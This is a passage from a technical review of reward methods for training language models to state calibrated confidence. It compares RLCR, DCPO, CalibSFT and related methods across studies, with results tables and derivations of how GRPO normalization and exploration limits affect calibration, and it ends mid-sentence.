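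The method transferred only partly to two other models trained on HotpotQA. OLMo-2-7B reached an ECE of 0.09, but Qwen3-8B's was 0.23. Their Brier scores on HotpotQA were 0.24 and 0.28, and a constant confidence would have scored 0.24 for either model. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE rose to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B but fell to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. Both models separated right answers from wrong ones better on those tasks, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.71, compared with 0.58 for each on HotpotQA. The paper does not explain why Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on tasks it had not been trained on.

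Damani and colleagues also varied the reward for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic rule gave slightly worse results on HotpotQA, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07. In another run, they started from the model trained only on the correctness reward and applied the Brier reward only to the text after the answer. This kept accuracy at 62.0% and brought ECE down to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53.

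The weak AUROC is surprising, because Bani-Harouni and colleagues obtained values above 0.85 by rewarding only the confidence tokens. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model trained only for correctness may be a poor starting point, since its responses have become less varied. The two studies also used different models and questions, so we can't determine the cause of the difference by comparing them.

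A third alternative gave one point for a right answer, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.31 when the researchers asked it to answer every question and state a confidence. This reward trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one half, so it does little to teach finer distinctions.

### The supervised warm-up

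After training on mathematics, the model's written analyses of its own uncertainty were generic and rarely referred to specific steps of the solution, so Damani and colleagues tried adding a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They took the base model's solutions to 500 problems, had DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each one, and fine-tuned the base model to imitate the combined text, which contained no confidence numbers.

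This variant had the lowest ECE in mathematics (0.08) and on unfamiliar tasks (0.18). But its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, 7 points below RLCR without the warm-up. When the researchers read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. They had first suspected that the model had forgotten what it knew.

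Adding a prompt line that told the model not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit the model learned by training on numerical answers. The same line worsened ECE from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the variant's apparent calibration advantage therefore came with the misplaced answers, perhaps because the model stated low confidence after them.

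### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR rewards calibrated confidence and has the model write about its uncertainty before stating a number. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers tested both the RLCR model and the correctness-only model with and without the written analysis.

| Training reward | Analysis at test time | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
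|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| Correctness and Brier | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

On HotpotQA, most of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) came from adding the Brier term to the reward. This lowered ECE by 0.28 without the analysis and by 0.31 with it. The analysis lowered ECE by 0.03 under the correctness-only reward and by 0.06 under RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, the Brier term lowered ECE by about 0.2 and the analysis lowered it by 0.05 to 0.07.

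ECE may understate the value of the analysis, however. Without it, the RLCR model had a Brier score of 0.23 on HotpotQA, hardly better than the 0.24 from stating the same confidence for every answer. With it, the score was 0.21. This would fit with the reward teaching the model roughly how often it is right, and the analysis helping it judge which answers are more likely to be right.

The test removes the analysis only after training, and a model that never wrote one during training might have learned to do without it. Damani and colleagues trained a model without any analysis on a small artificial task. They gave the model up to five draws from a random source with five possible outcomes, and it had to predict the next draw. It reached an ECE of 0.02 with 34.4% accuracy, but the uncertainty in this task is much simpler than in HotpotQA.

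In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained some classifiers to predict correctness from the RLCR model's responses, with the stated confidence removed, and others to predict it from the correctness-only model's responses, which contain no analysis. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted better from the RLCR responses, but at 7 billion parameters the two kinds did about equally well. A large enough classifier can apparently find the signs of a likely error in the solution itself, while a smaller one benefits from having them written out.

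### Consistency across repeated answers

Someone who asks a model a question only once sees one stated confidence, so it matters how much that number would vary on another run. Damani and colleagues kept a solution and its answer fixed and had the RLCR model write several analyses of them. The standard deviation of the resulting confidences was low for most questions, but it was noticeably higher when the model also wrote a new solution each time. Averaging the confidences from several analyses of one answer modestly improved the Brier score.

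Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) viewed the same method less favourably in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with RLCR and sampled eight responses per question. For one question, three responses gave the same correct answer, the song title "Take It Easy", with three different confidences. Across 1,000 questions, stated confidence varied widely among responses whose answers had the same meaning.

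The two findings are compatible because Damani and colleagues held the whole solution fixed, while Yu and colleagues held only the answer fixed. Some of the variation in confidence may be justified, since one line of reasoning can support an answer better than another. But two users who ask the same question and get the same answer may still see quite different confidence scores.

Adding up a model's confidences in contradictory answers is a stricter check, and it needs no answer key. Suppose a model names three different winners of an award over repeated runs, with average confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. At most one answer can be right, so the confidences should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.5. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar tasks its sums exceeded 1, though they were closer to 1 than those of the model trained only on correctness.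 The RLCR model can therefore still state high confidence in several contradictory answers.

### Choosing among answers by stated confidence

Stated confidence can also help a system choose among several responses to one question. A plain majority vote picks the most frequent answer, while a confidence-weighted vote counts each response in proportion to its stated confidence. If three responses give answer A with confidences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give answer B with 0.6 and 0.5, A wins the plain vote by three to two, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.1 to 0.8. The simplest alternative is to take the response with the highest confidence.

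Damani and colleagues tested these rules with the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. Averaged over seven question sets, weighting votes by stated confidence was more accurate than counting them equally or choosing the most confident response. It was also more accurate than weighting them by the probability the model had assigned to each response.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. The probes were far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, yet choosing the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a plain majority vote. When the probes ranked only answers to the same question, their AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.64, lower than the overall AUROC on every test. The probes mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it could not, which is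 little help in choosing among answers to one question. Stated confidence may have the same limitation.

Choosing the most confident response also biases its stated confidence. Suppose a model answers a question twice. Each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, whether or not the answer is right. The average stated confidence is 0.6, which matches the accuracy.

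Now suppose a system keeps only the more confident answer. Both answers have a confidence of 0.4 a quarter of the time, and at least one has 0.8 the rest of the time. The average confidence of the chosen answer is

$$0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.7.$$

The chosen answers are still right only 60% of the time, because the stated confidence was unrelated to correctness. Selection alone has made the average confidence 10 percentage points too high. Choosing from eight answers instead of two would raise the average to almost 80%.

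The bias comes from variation in stated confidence that doesn't reflect the chance of being right. If answers with 0.4 confidence were right 40% of the time and those with 0.8 were right 80% of the time, regardless of the other answer's confidence, the selected answers would be right 70% of the time, matching their average confidence of 0.7. Real models are somewhere between these cases. A developer who selects answers by confidence therefore needs to measure calibration again after the selection, because the calibration error measured on single responses doesn't carry over to the selected ones.

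### Independent tests and larger models

Tan and colleagues trained three smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, with the same reward. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated and solved 95.3% of the easy problems, 74.8% of the medium ones and 31.2% of the hard ones, compared with 95.4%, 75.5% and 32.3% after correctness-only training. Qwen3-4B's average confidence on a second mathematics set was harder to interpret because many of its responses had an invalid format.

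The results also seem stable across training runs. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR using different random seeds and obtained an AUROC of 0.82 on tasks from the training domain and 0.69 on other tasks, with a spread of less than 0.01 for both. Adding a supervised stage before RLCR, designed to give the model better-scaled confidence, raised these figures to 0.86 and 0.72.

Yu and colleagues found weaker calibration. They trained only a small set of added parameters, using 10,000 HotpotQA questions that included supporting paragraphs, and tested the models on four question sets without such paragraphs. The average ECE was 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.18 for Mistral-7B, with AUROCs of about 0.7.

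The missing paragraphs explain part of the difference from the original results. When Yu and colleagues supplied them, the HotpotQA error of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.24 to 0.12. More lenient grading may explain some of the rest, because a model that has learned how often it passes a strict check will look underconfident under a looser one. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, and it accepted 69.7% of them, while exact matching in the original study accepted 62.1%.

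The same study contains the largest RLCR runs among these papers, and the resulting models were poorly calibrated. The average ECE over the four question sets was 0.34 for Qwen3-14B and 0.41 for Qwen3-32B. Both models' confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.72, so the main problem was the overall level of confidence.

Yu and colleagues did not report the two models' stated confidence before training, so their results alone can't show whether RLCR improved it. Xi and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-14B without RLCR and found an ECE of 0.18 on TriviaQA and 0.44 on NQ-open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The RLCR version had 0.18 and 0.39. Prompts, graders and samples differed between the two studies, but the comparison gives little sign that RLCR corrected the larger model's confidence on questions without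 supporting text.

A model of this size can learn to state better-calibrated confidences. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidences in Qwen3-14B's own responses with their probe's estimates, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. On unfamiliar question sets, the fine-tuned model's average ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the original model. The disappointing RLCR results may therefore come from the training data, the limited set of trainable parameters or the change of test conditions, but no experiment has yet separated these possible causes.

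The successful RLCR results so far all come from open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, on questions with short answers that a program or another model can check. None of these studies trained a frontier model with this reward.

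## Why training stops short of the best policy

A reward determines which policy (set of response probabilities) would score highest. Training starts from an existing model and changes it in small steps, using only the responses the model happens to write. Under RLCR, the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right, but the trained models described so far all fell short. There are at least three possible reasons. The model may rarely try a better confidence number, improvements in accuracy and calibration may require opposite changes, or the training algorithm may distort the reward before using it.

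### Numbers the model rarely states

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of their mathematics training questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any training on confidence. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the numbers were high after wrong answers too. A model that almost never states 0.3 gets almost no feedback during training on how 0.3 would be rewarded.

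The paper's Proposition 1 makes this precise. Suppose the model has written an answer with probability $p$ of being right and can now state one of the values $c_1, \dots, c_K$. It computes an internal score $\eta_i$ for each value and turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_i$. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the value $c_i$ earns $u_i = -[p(1-p) + (c_i - p)^2]$ on average, and the model as a whole earns $J = \sum_j \pi_j u_j$. The slope of $J$ with respect to each score is

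$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The bracket is how much better $c_i$ does than the model's current average. The factor $\pi_i$ shrinks the update when the model rarely states $c_i$. If one value has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the absolute values of the slopes sum to at most $2\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. Stating 0.3 earns −0.21 on average and stating 0.95 earns −0.63, but the slope for 0.3 is only about 0.004. If the model stated both equally often, the slope would be 0.106, about 25 times as large.

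The proposition limits only the speed of learning. The slope for 0.3 is small but positive, so the model states 0.3 more often over time, and the updates grow as it does. In this simplified setting, the time a number takes to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its initial probability $\pi_i$, so a number that starts at one in a thousand takes about ten times as long as one that starts at one in a hundred. A real model also shares its parameters across questions, so learning to state 0.3 after one answer may make it more likely to do so after others.

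Proposition 2 gives the cost of staying concentrated. Let $m_\delta$ be the probability that the stated confidence lies within a distance $\delta$ of $p$. Then the expected Brier score satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[(c - z)^2] \ge p(1-p) + \delta^2(1 - m_\delta).$$

The stated number does not affect the first term. The second term is at least $\delta^2$ whenever the stated number is at least $\delta$ away from $p$. If $p$ is 0.3 and the model never states less than 0.8, the expected score is at least $0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46$. This bound applies to any model, regardless of how it was trained. It shows how much concentration raises the expected score, but only experiments can show whether concentration persists after training.

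When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few different confidence values per question. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had apparently adjusted its general level of confidence without learning to lower it enough on harder problems.

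The benchmark results are more favourable to RLCR than the training curve is. Average AUROC rose from 0.72 in the original model to 0.82 after RLCR on eight mathematics tests, and from 0.66 to 0.69 on eight sets of other questions. These increases are hard to reconcile with the flat training curve unless the two come from different questions. Concentration therefore seems to have limited what the model learned, but the model still became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

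### A supervised start

A model that rarely states low confidence can be taught to do so before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues do this with a stage of supervised fine-tuning called CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses to each training question and replace the confidence stated in each response with a target that combines the model's success rate on the question with whether that response was right. They fine-tune the model on the edited responses.

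The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Training on all the targets would have replaced one narrow set of numbers with another, so the researchers drew equally many responses for each target value.

They also had to avoid teaching the model its own mistakes. The low targets come mostly from wrong responses, whose reasoning the model should not imitate. CalibSFT uses all responses to train the confidence tokens, but only correct ones to train the reasoning and answer:

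$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{reasoning}}^{\text{correct}} + \beta\,L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{all}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

Each loss is an average over its own tokens, so a long solution does not outweigh the few tokens that state the confidence number. Damani and colleagues tried a supervised warm-up before RLCR. It contained written analyses of uncertainty but no numbers, so it could not directly widen the range of stated confidence.

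Wang and colleagues tested the stage on Qwen3-8B with five methods: RLCR, the logarithmic reward from *Rewarding Doubt*, Ma and colleagues' DCPO, and two other methods that train accuracy and confidence together, CoCA and C3RL. In each pair of figures, the first is the result without CalibSFT and the second is the result with it.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
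|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Average accuracy also rose, by 1.2 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 on other questions. For RLCR, the correlation between accuracy and average confidence across mathematics tests rose from 0.77 to 0.96, so the model's stated confidence was more consistently lower on harder tests.

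Supervised training alone was not enough. CalibSFT cut ECE in mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14, but on other questions it lowered AUROC from the original model's 0.66 to 0.61. Adding RLCR raised AUROC on those questions to 0.71.

These gains do not prove that a lack of exploration was the problem, because CalibSFT both makes low confidence scores more common and teaches the model which of its responses should get them. Comparing confidence formats helps somewhat to separate the two effects. With only three labels (low, medium and high), there is little to explore, and adding CalibSFT to RLCR lowered ECE by 0.02 in mathematics and 0.04 elsewhere. With probabilities to two decimal places, it lowered ECE by 0.05 and 0.15. The larger reductions on the finer scale fit the exploration explanation. But AUROC in mathematics improved slightly more with three labels (0.06) than with the finer scale (0.05),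 so some of the benefit probably comes from CalibSFT's training targets.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation. They state in Proposition 4.2 that when a model is overconfident, the update that raises accuracy conflicts with the update that improves calibration.

For a response $y$ to a given question, let $R(y)$ be 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence that goes with it. The model's accuracy $A$ on the question is the average of $R$ over all the responses it might write, and its overall confidence $C$ is the average of $\phi$ over the same responses. A calibration loss $\ell(C, A)$ increases with $C$ whenever $C$ is greater than $A$.

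The proposition needs two premises:

- The model is overconfident on the question, so $C > A$.
- Its right responses tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones, so $\text{Cov}(R, \phi) > 0$.

Raising accuracy means moving probability from wrong responses to right ones. By the premise about covariance, the right ones carry higher confidence, so overall confidence rises. It was already too high, so the loss increases. In symbols,

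$$\langle \nabla A,\; \nabla(-\ell)\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi) < 0.$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is negative when a small step towards one goal moves away from the other. (Ma and colleagues weight it by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly each change in the parameters affects the model's output probabilities.)

The proof treats the accuracy inside the loss as fixed, although the same update changes it. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 after right answers and 0.7 after wrong ones, and is right 40% of the time. Its average confidence is 0.78, which is 0.38 too high. If training raises accuracy to 50% and the two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 0.80. The gap has then grown to 0.40 relative to the old accuracy, as the proposition predicts, but shrunk to 0.30 relative to the new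 one.

If accuracy can change and the loss is the squared gap $(C - A)^2$, the conflict disappears. Let $d$ be the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. The covariance is then $A(1-A)\,d$, and the same steps give

$$\langle \nabla A,\; \nabla(-\ell)\rangle = 2(C-A)\,A(1-A)\,(1-d).$$

Since $d$ cannot exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model, so raising accuracy improves the model's calibration. The published result would hold if the confidence target were a fixed number, such as a success rate measured before training.

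RLCR can create a different conflict, because the benefit of being right depends on the stated confidence. It scores each response against that response's own outcome. At a stated confidence $c$, a right answer gets a reward of $2c - c^2$ and a wrong one gets $-c^2$. The difference is $2c$, whereas under a correctness-only reward it is always 1. At a confidence of 0.9, RLCR gives a right answer 1.8 more than a wrong one, but at 0.1 it gives only 0.2 more. On hard questions, a model that honestly states low confidence may therefore get only a weak training signal towards better answers.

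The Brier term alone favours a wrong answer over a correct one when both are stated with the same confidence below 0.5, because a confidence such as 0.1 is closer to the wrong answer's target of 0 than to the correct answer's target of 1. Adding the reward for correctness removes this preference, since a correct answer then scores $2c$ more than a wrong one at the same confidence $c$, and $2c$ is never negative.

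The two parts of RLCR's reward can conflict during training, even though RLCR provably gives the highest expected reward for choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating an honest confidence in it. The proof identifies the best of all policies, while a gradient only reflects how small changes to the current model affect the reward. When the two parts disagree, some of each update cancels out, but the remainder still increases the total reward. The best policy stays the same, but the model learns more slowly, so training may end before the model reaches it.

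### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) gives different rewards to different parts of a response. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens depends only on correctness. The advantage for the confidence tokens depends on how far the stated number is from a target, which combines the correctness of that response with the accuracy of its group. If a response is right but states a confidence that is much too low, training fully reinforces its reasoning and discourages only the number.

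DCPO rewards the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately, but both rewards update the same parameters, so training one kind of token can still affect the other.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for about 120 steps with extended reasoning turned off. DCPO lowered the average ECE of stated confidence on five mathematics tests from 0.435 to 0.128. Average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as the 60.4% after GRPO with a correctness-only reward and higher than the 56.5% after RLCR.

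RLCR's average ECE was 0.139, so the two methods hardly differed in calibration. DCPO was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 against RLCR's 0.78 on MATH-500 and 0.91 against 0.82 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

The most direct test of decoupling is a version of DCPO without it. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258, which suggests that separate rewards help. But this version was much worse calibrated than RLCR, which also uses a single combined reward. DCPO's confidence reward may be a poor one to add to a correctness reward. If so, this test is weaker evidence about combining correctness with a Brier term.

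### How much accuracy a calibration reward costs

Estimates of how much RLCR lowers accuracy range from about four percentage points to none. The table compares models trained from the same starting point with different rewards. DeepMath is one of the sets of mathematics problems that Tan and colleagues used.

| Study and model | Test | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | not tested |
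| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | DeepMath, easy problems | 53.1% | 51.1% | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics tests | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Five mathematics tests | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Eight mathematics tests | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

Across four datasets and several levels of difficulty, Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-3B range from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.1. Only Ma and colleagues report a loss of about four points. Wang and colleagues found no loss, although they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same DeepScaleR mathematics problems.

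Part of the disagreement may come from prompts. Ma and colleagues measured the 60.4% without asking for a confidence. When they did ask, the same correctness-only model got 57.4% right, less than a point above RLCR. That figure may be unfair to correctness-only training, because the model had not written confidences during training, while the RLCR model had. A fair comparison would use a correctness-only model that states a confidence throughout training, as in Tan and colleagues' runs, where the loss in accuracy was at most about two points.

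The evidence therefore suggests that the shortfall is small in most settings and larger under some training conditions. Given Wang and colleagues' result, a large shortfall is probably not inherent in the reward.

Yu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model was poorly calibrated after training with RLCR, with an ECE of 0.34 on factual questions. But when Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with RLCR, its average ECE on their mathematics tests was 0.14, so the method can evidently work at that size, at least in mathematics.

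### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Under a proper scoring rule, honest probabilities get the highest average score, but this guarantee assumes that training uses the scores unchanged. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the division can favor an exaggerated probability over an honest one.

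One study used questions about events with random outcomes. In each response, the model states the probability that the event will happen, and the same outcome determines the scores of all the responses in the group.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and in a group of four responses, three state a probability of 0.7 and one states 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the responses that state 0.7 each earn −0.09 and the one that states 0.9 earns −0.01. If it doesn't, they earn −0.49 and −0.81. The table shows the rewards for the response that states 0.9.

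| Advantage of stating 0.9 | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the group's mean | +0.06 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1.73 | −1.73 | +0.69 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the large loss in the 30% of cases where the event does not happen outweighs the small gain in the other 70%, so training discourages 0.9. But the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.139 when the event does not happen and 0.035 when it does, so dividing by it magnifies the gain four times as much as the loss. The gain and loss become equal in size, and because the event happens more often than not, training reinforces 0.9.

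More generally, let $\hat p$ be the stated probability and $r(\hat p, a)$ its reward when the outcome is $a$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For large groups, the expected advantage is roughly

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat p, 1) - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat p, 0) - \mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards under each outcome. If the two standard deviations were equal, division would only change the scale. As the model's numbers gather above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$, and the penalty for overconfidence loses weight. The numbers then move further up, which increases the imbalance.

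Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO with the logarithmic reward in a simulation with 20 kinds of event. GRPO learned to assign the highest available probability to every kind that happened more than half the time, and the lowest to the others. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced it to 0.002, and PPO reached 0.005.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. On genes held out from training, the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The comparison may overstate the harm in practice, because the researchers evaluated a late version of the GRPO model to see the eventual effect of training.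 Its reward on validation questions had started to fall much earlier, which would have given a developer a reason to stop.

The result does not directly apply to confidence in a model's own answers. Under RLCR, each response has its own outcome, and a group often contains both right and wrong answers. All responses in a group share one divisor, so gains and losses within the group keep their relative sizes.

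The result changes when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong. Suppose a model sees two kinds of question that it cannot tell apart. It always answers the first kind correctly, which makes up 70% of the questions, and always gets the other 30% wrong. The honest confidence is 0.7. Each group has a single outcome, so the arithmetic is the same as in the table, and division favours 0.9.

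Neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues divide by the standard deviation when they train with the Brier term. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues include the division in their papers' formulas, so it may have contributed to the narrow range of high confidence numbers that Wang and colleagues found after RLCR. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the same distortion for the Brier score but did not train a model using that score, so the size of the effect in RLCR is unknown.

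### A fixed reward for "uncertain"

Some methods let a model declare itself uncertain instead of stating a number. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and a declaration of uncertainty a fixed amount $r$ in between. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, analysed how GRPO responds to such a reward. If the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in a group are $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$, an uncertain response has the advantage

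$$A_u = \frac{r(1 - P_u) - P_r}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose $r$ is 0.8. In a group with six right responses, one wrong and one uncertain, the mean reward is 0.85, so training discourages the uncertain response. In a group with one right response, four wrong and three uncertain, the mean is 0.425. The three uncertain responses exceed this mean by a total of 1.125 and the right one exceeds it by 0.575, so training pushes harder towards declining to answer than towards the right answer.

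In the easier case, GRPO is following the reward correctly, although Zeng and colleagues describe both cases as bias in the advantage. The formula is negative exactly when the accuracy of the attempted answers exceeds $r$, and at that accuracy an attempt earns more reward than declining. A developer who wants more caution there needs a higher $r$. The harder case is closer to the exploration problem. Declining earns the most reward at the model's present ability, so the model may stop attempting questions it could have learned from.

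Training runs showed both patterns. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weak at mathematics, expressed uncertainty on every training problem when $r$ was 0.5 or higher. Qwen3-8B, which is much stronger, almost never did so.

Zeng and colleagues' method, UCPO, compares right and wrong responses only with each other. It then gives each uncertain response the advantage of a right one, multiplied by a factor that grows when wrong answers are common and shrinks when right answers or declarations of uncertainty are common. After UCPO, Llama-3.1-8B declined 39% of mathematics questions and got 28.5% of those it attempted right, compared with 20.1% after ordinary GRPO. Without the changing factor, it declined about 80%.

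The factor prevents collapse but makes the behaviour harder to interpret. With a fixed $r$, declining means the model's chance of being right is below $r$. Under UCPO, that threshold changes with the mix of responses in each group, so declining no longer corresponds to a particular probability.

### A sound reward that lost accuracy

One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested shows how far training can fall short of theory. Their Brier-log hybrid gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The expected reward and its slope are

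$$E(c, p) = c + (1-p)\ln(1-c), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}.$$

The reward therefore peaks at $c = p$, where it equals $p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This value increases with $p$, so the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. In theory, the hybrid is as sound as RLCR.

When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on DeepMath with the hybrid reward, its accuracy was 33.1% on easy problems, 22.6% on medium ones and 29.2% on hard ones, compared with 53.1%, 39.4% and 41.9% after correctness-only training. On the other three datasets, the hybrid reward lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The researchers describe the accuracies of their sound rewards as broadly similar to those of correctness-only training and do not single out DeepMath as an exception. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot have caused the lower accuracy on DeepMath,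 because they left that step out.

One possible cause is that the model starts out overconfident. A model can always give up by writing a wrong answer with a confidence near 0, which earns a reward of about 0. Attempting the question earns at least that much on average if the stated confidence is accurate, but may earn less if it is inflated. Under RLCR, stating confidence $c$ in an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct earns an expected reward of $2pc - c^2$, so an attempt beats giving up only if $p$ exceeds $c/2$. Under the hybrid, $p$ must exceed $1 + c/\ln(1-c)$.

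The table gives this break-even accuracy for a model that still states a confidence of 0.95. It includes two other sound rewards from the same study: Overconfidence-4, which punishes overconfidence less than the Brier score does, and Underconfidence-4, which punishes it more.

| Reward | Accuracy at which an attempt beats giving up | Accuracy on easy DeepMath problems after training |
|---|---|---|
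| Correctness only | 0% | 53.1% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 36% | 53.2% |
| RLCR | 48% | 51.1% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 58% | 49.5% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 68% | 33.1% |

Under RLCR, a model that is right half the time but states a confidence of 0.95 would earn slightly more by attempting a problem than by giving up, but under the hybrid it would earn much less by attempting. It could avoid this lower reward by lowering its stated confidence, as the best policy requires, or by giving up. If it learns to give up before it learns to lower its confidence, it rarely writes the right answers that would teach it to attempt problems again.

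The pattern in the table fits this explanation but does not establish it. The hybrid reduced accuracy by less than two points on the hard questions in a modified version of HotpotQA, where the model was right only about a fifth of the time. A model that gave up selectively should also lose the most on the problems it finds hardest, but on DeepMath the hybrid removed 38% of the right answers to easy problems and 30% of those to hard ones. The model may have given up indiscriminately, or its reasoning or formatting may have deteriorated for another reason.

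If initial overconfidence is the cause, a supervised stage such as CalibSFT before reinforcement learning should prevent much of the loss, because the model would no longer begin by stating 0.95 after most answers. Wang and colleagues tested five methods, but not this combination.

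## Which probability the number is meant to report

A confidence of 0.7 could mean that this answer has a 70% chance of being right. It could also mean that the model gets this question right in 70% of its attempts, or that it would give the same answer again 70% of the time. Prompts seldom specify which of these the model should report. During training, the model learns to state whichever quantity earns the most reward. RLCR rewards the model for reporting the first, the chance that this answer is right. Other methods reward something slightly different, or have the model state the number at another point in the response.

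### This response or this question

Suppose a model answers one question eight times and gets it right five times. RLCR compares the confidence in each response with that response's own outcome, so the target after a wrong answer is 0. A reward could instead use the group's success rate, 0.625, as the target for all eight responses. Averaging the two targets gives 0.3125 after a wrong answer and 0.8125 after a right one.

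CalibSFT, the supervised stage from Wang and colleagues, uses the equal mix. DCPO's confidence reward also uses a mix, and Ma and colleagues tested a variant that uses only the success rate.

The success rate is the steadier target, because one lucky or unlucky response changes it by only an eighth. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, calculated how much steadier. Let $\gamma$ be the weight on the response's own outcome, $G$ the number of responses in the group, and $p(x)$ the chance that the model answers question $x$ correctly. The variance of the target for that question is

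$$\left[\gamma^2 + \frac{1-\gamma^2}{G}\right] p(x)\,(1-p(x)).$$

They also derived the cost. Let $\mu$ be the chance that this particular response is right, given the reasoning it contains. Under a squared-error loss, the best number to report is

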